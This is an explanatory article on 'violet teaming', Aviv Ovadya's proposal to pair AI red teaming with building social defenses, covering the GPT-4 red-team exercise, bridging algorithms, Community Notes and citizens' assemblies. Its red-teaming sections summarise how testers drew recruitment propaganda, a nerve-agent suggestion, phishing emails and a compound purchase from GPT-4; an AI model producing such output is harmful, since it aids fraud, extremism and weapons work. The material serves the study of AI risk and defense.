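# Violet teaming: pairing the red teaming of AI models with building defenses for society

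## Red-teaming GPT-4 and the proposal of March 2023

Violet teaming is a proposal for protecting society from harms that powerful AI models make possible. Under the proposal, people who find that a model could damage an institution or a public good such as trust would also support others in using the same model to build defenses against that damage. Aviv Ovadya, a researcher at Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, proposed it in March 2023. Ovadya had helped OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, test its language model GPT-4 before release, and thought such testing had to go further.

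The color in the name comes from computer security, where a red team attacks a system, with the owner's permission, to find its weak points, and a blue team defends it. Under the definitions in *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, from the US standards agency NIST, the red team should also demonstrate what works for the defenders, and the blue team has to defend the system over a significant period in realistic conditions. In a purple team exercise, according to Packt's *Understanding purple team exercises*, the two teams imitate an attacker together, watch how the security controls perform, and respond in real time, mainly to study how the teams interact.

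In all of these arrangements, the client owns the system being tested. A bank, for example, hires a red team to make itself safer. AI companies adopted the method, but the people a language model can hurt are mostly outside the company that owns it. Data & Society's *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a later study based on 26 interviews and observation at three public red-teaming events, examines whose interests red teaming protects. Ovadya's proposal is one answer to that question.

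### The GPT-4 exercise

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts to test it the same month. It engaged more than 50, according to its *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document that accompanied the model. Their fields included disinformation, chemistry, cybersecurity, nuclear risk, economics, law, education and healthcare. Murgia (2023) reported in *OpenAI's red team*, for the Financial Times, that the testing lasted six months. Each expert spent 10 to 40 hours on it, and most of those who spoke to the newspaper earned about $100 an hour. If 50 experts worked on those terms, OpenAI bought roughly 500 to 2,000 hours of testing for $50,000 to $200,000.

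Much of the work consisted of testers finding harmful answers and OpenAI fixing them. Paul Röttger, cofounder of a company that makes software to detect toxic content, asked the model for an Al Qaeda recruitment message, advice on self-harm and a white nationalist's Twitter bio. According to Smith (2023), *'The risk surface is massive'*, Röttger reported the harmful answers, OpenAI dealt with them, and the model later refused the same prompts. Other testers tried to get expert knowledge from the model. Andrew White, a chemical engineering professor, connected GPT-4 to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, and it suggested a new nerve agent and a place that could make it. Roya Pakzad, a researcher on technology and human rights, compared answers in English and Farsi and found more invented names, numbers and events in the Farsi ones. Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi and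 the only African on the team, got prejudiced answers about particular groups.

The findings closest to Ovadya's concern were about persuasion. GPT-4 was of limited use to con artists on its own, because it struggled to list targets and to use recent information in its messages. When given background on a target, though, it drafted realistic deceptive messages, and one tester used it to write tailored phishing emails to a company's employees. OpenAI also concluded that the model could rival human propagandists in many domains, particularly with a human editor, and that a large volume of false text might cast doubt on the whole information environment.

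OpenAI responded with training, monitoring and usage policies. It used prompts from the red team in the data that taught the model when to refuse, and the released GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. The company acknowledged that many risks remained and that some users would still get around the refusals. Near the end of the system card, it called for more research on "economic and social resilience", which is close to the gap Ovadya would soon describe.

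The red team had blind spots that matter for violet teaming. OpenAI conceded that it had recruited mostly people with advanced degrees or industry experience and with ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that its selection method probably favored risks that already concerned academics and AI firms. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal et al., 2024) later listed the natural sciences, autonomous and power-seeking behavior, and cybersecurity as examples of the domains the company had prioritized for GPT-4. Those examples do not include institutions, although the team did include people who worked on law, education and democracy.

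### From finding threats to building defenses

Ovadya made the proposal in a Twitter thread on 16 March 2023 and then in an article for Wired. The account below uses the thread, the interview Meghan McCarty Carino published as *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, “red team” member says*, and the definition that *Violet teaming and Strategic Cooperation on AI-Driven Innovation* (Titus, 2023) quotes from the Wired article.

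The argument begins with GPT-4's effects on schools, markets, courts and public trust, none of which OpenAI runs. For example, according to the company's own system card, if several banks consult GPT-4 about economic risks at the same time, their decisions may align and create a new systemic risk.

Ovadya then claims that fixes inside the model cannot protect such institutions. In the bank example, for instance, each answer may be sound, so the model has nothing to refuse. In other cases, the harm depends on what the user does with an innocent-looking text. Fixing GPT-4 also doesn't fix other companies' models.

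Refusals do make misuse harder. Lauren Kahn, who tested whether GPT-4 would help with cyberattacks on military systems, found its responses considerably safer by the end of the exercise. But Ovadya wanted to make institutions able to withstand attacks, which is different from making attacks harder to mount. He told McCarty Carino that traditional red teaming is mostly about protecting the system itself.

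OpenAI also cannot repair the institutions itself. It can learn from hired experts that its model will be useful to swindlers, but it has no power to rewrite a court's rules of evidence or a bank's payment procedures, and few people would want it to have that power. The company does have the model months before anyone else, and it can share that head start with people who are in a position to build defenses. Ovadya therefore proposed an early-access incubator, in which outside teams would use the model to develop protective tools before its general release.

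Ovadya calls the whole sequence violet teaming. In the definition that Titus quoted, it means finding out how a system such as GPT-4 "might harm an institution or public good" and then supporting tools "using that same system to defend the institution or public good". Purple teaming already brings attackers and defenders together. Ovadya changed what they defend and added the condition that the defense should use the system that poses the threat.

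The thread gives two examples of what such teams might build. Detection tools would pick out fraud or manipulation in a stream of text. Contextualization engines help people understand online content by supplying context, such as where a claim came from and what is known about its source. Both are what Ovadya calls resilience technology, tools that help society withstand the effects of new technology.

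The thread lists resilience technology, risk mitigation and effective governance as three needs. Ordinary red teaming serves risk mitigation by making the model itself less dangerous, and governance is needed because somebody has to decide what a company may release and when. Ovadya did not present resilience technology as a substitute for the other two. The case for it in the interview was that, although many people were calling for slower development of systems like GPT-4, the economic incentives for slowing down did not exist, so society had to become resilient as fast as possible.

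### An illustration: convincing fraud

To see what the proposal would require in practice, suppose a red team testing an unreleased model finds that it writes convincing letters in the name of a firm's regular supplier, asking the accounts department to send future payments to a new bank account.

The company normally responds by training the model to refuse, which stops the clumsiest attempts. But a more careful criminal asks for a polite note telling customers about new bank details. Honest businesses need such notes too, and the model cannot tell the two requests apart.

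A violet team would then consider the public good that the letters put at risk beyond any one victim, which is the trust that lets businesses act on a written message without investigating it. A defensive tool would compare an incoming request with the supplier's earlier correspondence and the pending payment, and warn the clerk of any mismatch. Banks' fraud departments and email security firms could build it. A consumer organization might build a simpler version for small firms and households, which have no security staff.

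The AI company might give a few vetted builders access to the model four months before release and share the red team's examples with them in confidence. The builders would use the model to write thousands of fraudulent letters in different styles, find the ones their tool misses, and improve the tool. Two months before release, a few banks would try the tool on real payments. The builders would keep their access after release because criminals would keep changing their methods.

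Some arithmetic shows where the difficulty lies. Take a million messages, of which 1%, or 10,000, are fraudulent, and a detector that catches 95% of the fraud and wrongly flags 2% of the honest messages. It raises 9,500 correct alarms and 19,800 false ones, so about two alarms in three are false, and clerks will soon ignore them. If the builders can cut the rate of wrong flags to 0.1%, the false alarms fall to 990 and about nine alarms in ten are genuine. (These figures are invented; only the proportions matter.)

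Early access to the model helps with only one side of this calculation. A tool builder can use the model to generate any number of fraudulent letters, but measuring the rate of false alarms requires honest mail, which only the banks and their customers have. The builder therefore also needs a partner in the institution. Once the model is public, honest firms will write letters with it too, so a detector has to check what a letter asks for, because one that looks for machine-written prose will flag those firms. The best defense may be a rule, requiring no AI, that the clerk telephones the supplier on a known number before changing any bank details.

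### Which harms the same model can help to counter

The most distinctive part of the definition is the condition that defenders use the same system, which suits some harms much better than others. It is most plausible when the harm comes from large amounts of text, because a model that can write such text can usually also read and sort it. OpenAI's own work provided some evidence of this. The company used GPT-4 to refine the wording of its content policies and to label examples for its moderation classifiers, the programs that flag forbidden material, and found that it could build classifiers for new kinds of content faster than before. GPT-4 could also list the security flaws in a piece of code, which is as useful for fixing them as for exploiting them. These uses protect a product or a program rather than an institution, but they require the same skill.

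Contextualization engines are a harder case. A model can gather background on a doubtful claim, but readers may not act on it. *It's the Algorithm* reports a field experiment conducted with a web search engine, based on nearly half a million observations of people whose results pages contained links to misinformation websites. Moving those links down the page cut engagement with the sites by more than half, while informative interventions had no statistically significant effect. The experiment did not test the kind of engine Ovadya had in mind, and a tool that people choose to consult could do better than a notice they never asked for. Still, the result counts against the assumption that supplying context is enough, and it suggests that control over ranking gives more influence than writing explanations does.

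A defense built on an AI model also inherits that model's weaknesses. If GPT-4 invented more facts in Farsi than in English, as Pakzad's tests suggest, then a context tool built on it would be less reliable for Farsi readers, who may have fewer alternatives. In the bank example, a monitor built on GPT-4 could likewise share the blind spots of the advice it monitors.

With dangerous chemicals, the bottleneck is whether suppliers screen their orders. In one test, a red teamer equipped GPT-4 with search and purchasing tools, started from a harmless leukemia drug, and looked for similar compounds on sale. The supplier asked for a university or laboratory address, but the compound arrived at the tester's home. OpenAI could not establish whether the supplier had recognized a university researcher or made a mistake. A language model might help a supplier screen orders, but law and habit determine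 whether the supplier screens them at all.

Public trust is perhaps the most difficult good on Ovadya's list. OpenAI's system card cites the "liar's dividend", a term from the legal scholars Chesney and Citron for the advantage that dishonest people gain when everyone knows that evidence can be fake. A detector that often flags genuine documents as fake could add to that advantage by giving liars an excuse to dismiss real evidence.

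### Who pays, and who gets in early

Ovadya conceded that the incentives for slowing down are missing, and the incentives for building defenses are uneven too. A bank will pay for a fraud detector because it bears some of the losses from fraud. No single organization bears the loss when citizens stop believing what they read, so there is no obvious customer for a tool that protects them. Left to the market, violet teaming would probably produce good defenses for firms with money and few for the public goods it was meant to protect.

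Charities and public bodies could fill part of the gap. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organization, builds AI tools that allow small teams to work at internet scale, and a group like that is an obvious candidate for an incubator. But a tool also needs engineers, data from the institution, and years of maintenance, which are likely to cost far more than access to a model or the few hundred or few thousand hours that OpenAI bought for its red team. The interview leaves open who would pay for "supporting the implementation" of resilience technology, which seems to be the weakest point in Ovadya's original proposal.

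OpenAI could give an outside builder early access when it chose to, as its work on GPT-4's ability to interpret images shows. In March 2023, the month of the thread, it began working with Be My Eyes, which makes tools for people with impaired vision, on an application of that ability. OpenAI's *GPT-4V System Card* (2023) includes this work among the lessons of an early access period before the wider release. The resulting product was useful, but it was not designed as a defense.

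Choosing the builders is harder. Ahmad and colleagues list "picking early winners" among the risks of red teaming, because testers who see a model early may gain an unfair advantage in research or business. An incubator would give its builders that advantage deliberately. It would also have to decide which version of the model to share. A version with all its safeguards may refuse to write the fraudulent letters needed to develop a detector. Removing the safeguards would make the model dangerous if it leaked, and it would not behave like the product the public eventually gets.

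Ovadya told McCarty Carino that it was not sufficient to leave these choices to the AI companies, or to give everyone the technology so that everyone can defend themselves. He said he had been spending much of his time on another approach, in which a representative sample of the people a technology affects would decide where to draw the lines.

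## Ovadya's work on bridging and deliberation

In 2021, well before the GPT-4 exercise, Ovadya proposed that representative samples of the public make decisions for social media companies. In 2022 he also proposed changing what those companies' ranking systems reward, an approach he calls bridging.

The March 2023 thread lists effective governance as a need alongside resilience technology, and deliberation is Ovadya's answer to that need. The thread does not explicitly give bridging a similar role. Bridging's connection to violet teaming is an inference from their shared aim of protecting things that a company does not own but its product can damage, such as trust between people who disagree.

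### Why ranking by engagement rewards division

Facebook, YouTube and TikTok hold more posts than anyone could look at, so a program chooses what each user sees. It predicts how likely the user is to click on, like, comment on or share each post, combines the predictions into a score, and shows the posts that score highest. But a comment counts whether the reader is delighted or furious, so a post that insults half the country can move up the feed through both shares from one side and angry replies from the other.

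People who depend on attention adapt to this. In *Bridging Systems* (2023), Ovadya and Luke Thorburn, a researcher at King's College London, cite reports from people who write politicians' online messages and feel they need inflammatory language to compete. Ovadya had argued more broadly in *Bridging-Based Ranking*, a May 2022 Belfer Center report, that because attention turns into money and power, the ranking helps determine which politicians, journalists and entertainers succeed. He thought the popular remedies did not address this. A chronological feed rewards whoever posts most, and if users can choose their own ranking system, all the available systems may still reward divisive people.

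Hostility between supporters of rival parties has grown in many countries, but Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge that researchers still dispute whether digital media caused the increase. If digital media caused little of it, better ranking would do little to reverse it.

Bridging means increasing understanding and trust across divides, so that people can cooperate or at least argue productively. A ranking can support bridging by rewarding posts that win approval from people who usually disagree. Suppose a site shows two posts to the same 20 people, ten from each of two opposed groups. All ten people in one group and two in the other approve of post A, while five in each group approve of post B. Adding the two groups' approvals puts A first, by 12 to 10, but multiplying them puts B first, by 25 to 20.

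Multiplying also gives the writer of post A a reason to seek support from the other group. Everyone in the writer's own group already supports the post, but each new supporter from the other group adds ten points to the score. Multiplication is just a simple way to get this effect, and Ovadya and Thorburn do not prescribe a formula. They are much less confident in simply showing people more posts from the other side, because some research suggests that this can make relations worse.

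The main weakness of this scoring is that it can reward bland content. A cat video that pleases nine people in each group scores 81 and easily beats both posts. Ovadya and Thorburn concede that bridging could fill feeds with such material, and they suggest combining approval with other signals that reward more substantial content. They leave open which signals would work.

Majority prejudice is a more serious problem. If eight people in each group dislike the same small minority, a post attacking that minority scores 64. Ovadya and Thorburn raise this case and say that a platform may need extra constraints on the kinds of bridging it promotes. That seems right, but somebody then has to write the constraints. Measurement is also difficult. They cite a study in which one intervention reduced hostility between parties but increased support for political violence, so a platform that tracked only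 hostility would have counted it as a success.

### Community Notes and its rating model

X, formerly Twitter, uses a bridging algorithm to decide which fact-checks to publish. Under its Community Notes program, users write short notes that add context to posts that may mislead, and other users rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Meta modeled its own program on X's, according to *Community Notes* (2025). The contextualization engines in Ovadya's thread were also meant to supply context.

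The algorithm tries to predict every rating from a few hidden quantities. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the formula for the rating that user *u* will give note *n*:

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u \cdot f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the general tendency of all ratings, and $i_u$ measures how generous the rater is. $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, so their product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. $i_n$ measures how helpful the note is after the model accounts for generous raters and for raters who share the note's viewpoint. X publishes a note if $i_n$ reaches 0.40, and labels it not helpful if $i_n$ is −0.08 or lower. Notes in between need more ratings.

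The algorithm estimates all these quantities together and penalizes large values. The penalty coefficient is 0.15 for the generosity and helpfulness terms but only 0.03 for the viewpoint terms, so the model attributes approval to shared viewpoint where possible. A note earns a high helpfulness score only for approval that shared viewpoint does not explain.

A simplified example shows the effect. "Helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, every rater is at +1 or −1 on the viewpoint scale, all raters are equally generous, $\mu$ is 0.15, and the penalties are left out. Fifteen raters from one camp and five from the other rate two notes. All fifteen like the first note and all five dislike it, so it has 75% approval. Nine of the fifteen and three of the five like the second note, so it has 60% approval. A plain count favors the first note, but the model gives it a helpfulness of only 0.35,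 against 0.45 for the second, so only the second passes.

However, the rule is looser than the product in the earlier example. On the same assumptions, post A, with 100% approval in one group and 20% in the other, would score 0.45, and post B, with 50% in each, would score 0.35, so X would publish A. In this simplified version, the model stops the larger camp from winning just by submitting more ratings, but it does not require much support from the smaller one. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) describes the threshold more favorably, as ensuring high predicted ratings from both camps.

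One advantage of the system is that outsiders can check it, because X publishes the code and data. *Request a Note* (2025) reran the algorithm and got the same status as X for 99.7% of notes. This confirms that X applies the rule it publishes, but not that the rule picks accurate notes. Ovadya and Thorburn thought that good information appeared to go together with approval across viewpoints in Community Notes. The 2026 paper that gives the formula reports, as its title indicates, that an algorithmic intervention can reduce polarization in content moderation. That result is encouraging for the general approach, but it concerns polarization rather than accuracy.

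The evidence against the method concerns raters who do not behave as its model assumes. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) tested this with simulated notes whose true helpfulness and bias the researchers had set. They generated ratings, ran X's code on them, and compared the notes it published with the notes it should have published. They concluded that the system is vulnerable to both rater bias and manipulation. A simulation can't show how often manipulation happens on X, but the result is a warning for anyone who wants to use the method where an adversary has a strong motive to manipulate it, such as in an election.

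Bridging has problems even when raters are honest. Collecting votes takes time, and a misleading post can spread in the meantime. Bridging also can't help if nobody writes a note, as *Community Notes* points out, because there is nothing to rank. X uses a single viewpoint scale to avoid fitting noise, although it expects to add dimensions as the data grow. A single scale can represent one main divide, but it would probably miss agreement or hostility along a second, for instance between religious groups that each include people from the left and the right.

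For violet teaming, Community Notes is useful mainly as a precedent. It protects a shared information environment at the scale of a large platform and affects the incentives of everyone who writes a note, whereas a detector only judges one message at a time. It does not meet Ovadya's condition that the defense use the system that poses the threat, because its ranking needs no language model. *Bridging Systems* suggests extending the idea to models such as GPT-4, which could write statements that bridge a divide as well as select them. The paper warns that tools for improving how people handle conflict could be used to make conflict worse.

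X controls the arrangement, including the thresholds. Ovadya saw this difficulty early. The 2022 Belfer Center report recommends that the people a platform affects decide what its ranking should reward, and in a June 2022 talk, *Towards Platform Democracy*, he gave the choice of what to reward as one of his reasons for working on deliberation. His own work therefore links bridging to deliberation, though it does not link bridging to violet teaming.

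### Platform democracy and citizens' assemblies

In the Belfer Center's *Towards Platform Democracy* (2021), Ovadya proposed that companies put their hardest policy questions, such as whether Facebook should carry political advertising, to citizens' assemblies. He called this idea platform democracy. He argued that neither chief executives nor governments reliably gain by serving the public on such questions. He thought referendums were no better, because hardly anyone voted when Facebook tried one.

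A citizens' assembly resembles a large jury. The organizers choose members by lottery so that the group reflects the variety of the population, and pay them for their time. Over one to three weekends, the members study the question, hear from experts and interested parties, and discuss the material in small groups with a trained facilitator. They then spend at least one more weekend developing proposals and voting on them. The hearings are public so others can follow how the members reached their view, but the small groups meet in private. Ireland has held an assembly on abortion, and France held one on climate policy after the Yellow Vest protests.

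In Ovadya's example about American political ads, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, pays a fixed sum to a neutral organizer, which invites users to enter a lottery and selects about 100 of them. Facebook promises in advance to adopt any recommendation that wins more than 70% of the vote, or to explain in detail why it is rejecting any that wins more than 50%, or both. The advance promise is important because otherwise the company could wait to see whether it likes the recommendations.

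Twitter agreed to a pilot, which stalled when the company changed hands in 2022. According to *Reimagining Democracy for AI* (2023), Ovadya's essay in the Journal of Democracy, Meta ran a series of increasingly large pilots, ending with a deliberation across 32 countries in 19 languages about policies that involve trade-offs between privacy and security. The participants' conclusions were meant to guide Meta, which kept the final decision. Ovadya considered the process far from perfect, including in how democratic it was, but a valuable first step.

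The essay extends platform democracy to AI companies. Ovadya fears that a few corporations or authoritarian states will control the most powerful systems, or that everyone will have unrestricted use of them. To avoid both outcomes, he wants assemblies that can settle questions across borders, run by specialist organizations with help from AI. A company might convene one every quarter, for example, to revise the principles its models follow.

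The part about AI assistance comes closest to violet teaming and is nearly the same idea, though Ovadya does not use the term. He suggests that models like GPT-4 could translate between participants, explain the views of interested parties, and propose statements that people on both sides might accept. They could also summarize evidence, particularly if developers stop them from inventing facts. A technology that threatens public debate would help the public decide how to govern it. Ovadya ends by calling it "a great gift" that the technology may help to overcome the problems it creates.

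Deliberation could also fill a gap in the original proposal, which left open who would choose the builders and the harms they work on. *Frequently asked questions*, published by the AI & Democracy Foundation, the nonprofit Ovadya leads, distinguishes questions of value from technical questions and assigns mainly questions of value to assemblies. Under that division, an assembly could decide whether courts or schools should get help first, or how much risk of a leak is acceptable when builders receive a model without its safeguards, while engineers would test whether a fraud detector works.

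### How much power an assembly has

Companies can use the word "democratic" for anything from a survey to a binding vote. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, offered a scale for telling these apart, the Democracy Levels. The scale measures how much of a decision an organization has handed over, and the paper illustrates it with rules on how AI systems may try to persuade people:

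| Level | Who holds the power | Example: rules on AI persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The company alone | The company writes the rules. |
| L1 | The company, after taking advice | An assembly makes recommendations, and the company interprets them. |
| L2 | The assembly, subject to a veto on terms fixed in advance | The assembly writes the rules, and the company applies them unless it amends or vetoes them. |
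| L3 | The assembly, with no veto | The company applies the rules unless an agreed procedure finds them infeasible. |
| L4 | The assembly, which also meets automatically under set conditions | A planned model deployment triggers a new binding process. |
| L5 | A system of democratic bodies that check one another | Those bodies also decide when and how to revisit the rules. |

Most existing efforts are near the bottom of the scale. Meta's Community Forums on AI are at L1, and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI arguably is too. In Anthropic's project, a roughly representative group of Americans proposed and rated principles for a model. Anthropic merged and slightly reworded the results, trained a research model on them, and later used one clause for a model it released. Ovadya and colleagues think the exercise could have reached L2 if Anthropic had fixed the criteria for accepting or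 rejecting principles beforehand.

A high level does not guarantee a good process, and an organization that moves up the scale with a poor process binds itself to poor decisions. Meta's Oversight Board, a panel of experts, is at L4 because its decisions about individual posts are binding, but Meta did not design it to represent the public. The paper therefore adds separate questions about quality, such as whether members are well informed and whether the process can withstand manipulation.

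Ovadya and colleagues see the strongest case for sharing power when a decision harms outsiders who cannot easily opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify the expense. The harms that violet teaming addresses often fit this description. For example, a school cannot avoid the effects of its pupils having GPT-4.

### Companies that ignore the result

*The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* criticizes an OpenAI exercise on the grounds that a company can hold an assembly, enjoy the good publicity, and then do what it had planned anyway. The exercise would bind OpenAI only if the company later chose to be bound. The paper also argues that real democracy consists of people struggling over power and resources, which a well-run discussion cannot replace. *AI and Democratic Publics* likewise finds the emphasis on deliberation and lotteries insufficient.

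Ovadya's reply has become firmer. In 2021 he asked for a promise before each assembly. By 2026, the foundation said in *Who do you work with and how do you work with them?* that it aimed to help AI companies make irrevocable commitments under which some high-stakes decisions would automatically require public participation. The foundation also accepts that deliberation is only one of several tools a democracy needs.

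A company still needs a reason to sign a binding arrangement like this. Ovadya and colleagues argue that sharing power harms a company less than late regulation, a forced breakup or the loss of public trust. That is plausible for decisions that executives would rather not be responsible for, such as the rules on political ads, but much less plausible for a decision to delay a profitable model. The Oversight Board fits this pattern, since its rulings on single posts bind Meta but its advice on general policy does not.

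The foundation's other current work is mostly preparation, and it generally leaves running assemblies to others. It maintains the Democratic Capabilities Gap Map, which lists the research and tools that assemblies would need to cope with AI, and it advises funders, including on what it calls AI resilience. It also offers to help AI companies find ways to use their systems to strengthen democracy, which amounts to violet teaming for one public good.

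### Time and cost

Assemblies take a lot of people's time. One with 100 members who each give 40 hours uses 4,000 hours, not counting the facilitators, which is at least twice the time OpenAI paid for from its GPT-4 red team. The 2021 Belfer Center paper estimates that a company could finish the process in under three months, and Ovadya considers this cheap compared with an election. But it is still slow for violet teaming. In the fraud illustration, the builders had the model for four months before release, and an assembly that met first could use up three of them.

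AI might speed up deliberation. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, argue that it can lower the barriers to taking part without replacing human judgment. AI is more limited when it stands in for the participants. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) found that language models can produce discussion that meets the formal standards of deliberation, but that they often don't reason about an issue the way people do. Giving the models different personas did not fix this. The paper also expresses caution about the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that drafts statements of common ground, because its validation relied on participants ranking the drafts rather than deliberating with each other.

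AI can probably save time on translation and paperwork, but participants still need weekends to deliberate. Even the safer uses need competent supervision, and Weinberg (2026) argues in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity for it. Ovadya's 2023 essay suggests a more practical way to deal with the delay, which is to hold assemblies on a regular schedule instead of calling one for each question. A standing assembly could set priorities for defense before a company finishes training its next model, and the people building defenses could start work on the day they get access.

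## How others took up the term, 2023 to 2026

While Ovadya worked on deliberation, the term "violet teaming" spread mainly through biosecurity, the effort to prevent accidental and deliberate outbreaks of disease. Alexander Titus, previously the first principal director for biotechnology at the US Department of Defense, introduced the term to the field. In July 2023, four months after Ovadya's thread, Titus posted a preprint, *Violet Teaming AI in the Life Sciences*, which called for pairing research on the risks of AI in biology with research on the opportunities. Most later uses of the term can be traced to Titus, and its meaning changed as it spread.

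### A model that checks its own output

A month later, Titus and Russell (2023) gave a fuller statement of the idea in *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence*. They credit Ovadya with the idea but define it differently, as a combination of red teaming and blue teaming that adds social benefit as a design goal from the start.

Titus and Russell argue that testers usually look only at the model, while the harm depends on what people do "with, through, and because of" it. A violet team should therefore study laboratories, users and institutions as well as software, and should keep doing so because all of these change. Ovadya would probably agree with most of this, but wanted the work to produce a tool that somebody outside the AI company could use to defend an institution. Titus and Russell mostly want it to produce a better-designed AI system.

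Titus and Russell's main example is a biological design model, which generates DNA or protein sequences with properties the user wants. Such a model could help design a drug, but it might also generate part of a dangerous pathogen. They suggest that the model screen each sequence for warning signs, such as virulence and transmissibility, while generating it, so that a hazardous design never reaches the user.

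One technique they name is constrained optimization. They give no formula, but in its simplest form the idea is

$$\max_x f(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x) \le \tau$$

where $x$ is a candidate sequence, $f(x)$ measures how well it does the job the user asked for, $h(x)$ is its estimated hazard, and $\tau$ is the highest hazard the developer will accept. The model looks for the best sequence among those that pass the check. Titus and Russell would add adversarial training, in which developers look for cases that defeat the check and use them to improve it. A successful model would remain reliable at ordinary protein engineering while being less open to misuse than an unconstrained one. This was a proposal for research, and they did not report an experiment.

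The difficult part is $h$, which has to recognize hazards that may not resemble anything in its training data. A very cautious limit would block legitimate work on vaccines, which often involves parts of dangerous viruses. Titus and Russell also suggest releasing the screening method as open-source software. That would help other developers adopt it, but anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can remove the check.

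The example meets part of Ovadya's definition because the technology that creates the threat also helps contain it. But it is a fix inside the model and has the same limits as GPT-4's refusals. A tool closer to Ovadya's idea would help companies that make DNA to order recognize dangerous orders, whichever program designed the sequence.

Titus and Russell also apply the label very widely. They say that a US military research program on making AI harder to deceive had funded violet methods, and that the European Commission's proposed AI rules made the aims of violet teaming part of policy. When the label is used this widely, it is hard to say what careful work on AI safety it excludes.

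### From building defenses to weighing regulation

In October 2023, Titus spoke about violet teaming at the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. His slides quoted Ovadya's definition, then listed several needs that Ovadya had not included. Titus wanted researchers to measure opportunity costs, meaning the benefits that society gives up when it restricts a technology, and he wanted the public to discuss them. He thought the most important need was to train people who understood AI, engineered biology and biosecurity together.

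The goal in the slides is to maximize benefit while minimizing risk. In practice these conflict, because lowering the design model's hazard limit rules out some useful sequences along with the dangerous ones. Somebody has to decide how much benefit to give up for safety. Ovadya proposed a citizens' assembly for questions like this. Titus asked for a public dialogue, which is less specific about who decides.

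In December, Titus (2023) put more emphasis on opportunity costs in a written statement to a US Senate forum on doomsday scenarios. He used "violet teaming" to mean seeking advice on AI policy from economists, ethicists, healthcare providers, lawyers and social scientists, as well as AI developers and biosecurity specialists. He worried that fear of engineered pathogens would lead Congress to restrict AI too broadly, delaying new medicines and improvements in food production.

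Ovadya's violet team looks for ways a model might harm an institution, while the team Titus described to the Senate also looks for ways a restriction on models might harm the public. Their motives also differed, since Ovadya expected nobody to slow down AI development and Titus feared that government would slow it down too much.

Testers had told Titus that language models could assemble information useful for a biological attack. He reasonably asked them how much of it was already on the internet, and as far as he knew, nobody had compared the models' answers with what was available there. Without that comparison, a red team can show that a model gives dangerous answers but not how much danger the model adds.

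The statement did keep one important part of the original idea. Titus called using "the very technology of concern" for solutions a key aspect of violet teaming, and suggested that AI and automated laboratories could speed up the response to a new biological threat. He also recommended better screening by DNA manufacturers and a test of whether AI-designed sequences get past it more easily than expert-designed ones. He did not present this test as violet teaming, although it is closer to Ovadya's proposal than a panel of economists and lawyers is.

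The term stayed closely tied to Titus. He discussed the paper with Russell on *From Risk to Responsibility*, an episode of the MLSecOps Podcast for people who work on machine learning security. *Computing in the Life Sciences* (Donkor, Walsh and Titus, 2024), a review of the field's history, briefly covers violet teaming among future directions. It repeats the example of a model that screens its own sequences and cites Titus and Russell for the concept.

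### The 2026 workshop

In *Violet Teaming in Practice*, published three years after the first proposals, Batalis, Connors and colleagues (2026) described a workshop built around the idea. Most of them work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology or at Texas A&M University. The US National Science Foundation funded the project, and Titus was one of two people who advised on the design.

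The subject was AI for pathogen-agnostic biosurveillance, which continuously checks samples from people and the environment for any bacterium, virus or other organism that might cause disease, whereas conventional programs test for a list of known pathogens. The organizers chose this subject because it could improve public health and defense but had also raised concerns about misuse.

The organizers divided the experts into groups of four or five. Each group was meant to include a biosurveillance researcher, a technical specialist such as a computational biologist, someone with experience of government programs or policy, and a security specialist. An organizer moderated each group and took notes. Each of the three sessions had about an hour of discussion followed by a short debriefing.

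In the first session, the participants acted as a Defense Department advisory committee and proposed the AI capability that would most improve biosurveillance. In the second, they played a well-funded group of attackers deciding whether that capability was worth acquiring. In the third, they played government program managers who had to put it into service and deal with the weaknesses they had just found. The capability was hypothetical, though based on current technical limits.

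In the second session, the groups found that the capabilities they were discussing were of little use for designing more dangerous pathogens, and that an attacker who tried to use them for this would make the work harder than necessary. Public debate about AI and biology had concentrated on that threat. The groups thought it more likely that somebody would tamper with the monitoring system to produce false alarms, which could distract officials from a real attack or destroy their confidence in the system.

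One group considered an intruder who makes the system display a false laboratory result. Better computer security would make this less likely but could not rule it out, so the group proposed that officials telephone the laboratory to confirm any result with serious consequences. Like the clerk's call to the supplier in the fraud illustration, this remedy suggests that Ovadya's condition about using the same system can distract from the best defense.

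The telephone call exposes results altered after they left the laboratory, but not mistakes or manipulation in the laboratory's own data. Like the fraud detector, it works only if false alarms are rare.

In one case, the experts on government pointed out that a promising proposal required legal powers the agency in the scenario lacked, and the group revised it. They also raised the problems of classified information, unstable funding and limits on data sharing. Testing a model by itself would not reveal these problems, which can easily stop a useful tool from reaching the people who need it.

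### How much the workshop shows

Batalis and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence consists of their own observations. They had no comparison group, measured no outcome, and describe the workshop as a pilot rather than a template. Their report gives the size of the groups but not the number of groups or participants. They say the format produced insights people would otherwise have missed, but their evidence can't show whether the format was responsible. Well-chosen experts might have come up with the telephone call in an ordinary three-hour meeting.

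A better test would not be especially hard to run. Organizers could assign the same capability to a dozen groups. Half would follow the three sessions, and half would hold a conventional red-teaming discussion of equal length. Outside experts would then rate the resulting risks and remedies without knowing which groups produced them. The test would show only what experts thought of the ideas, since nobody would have tried them in practice.

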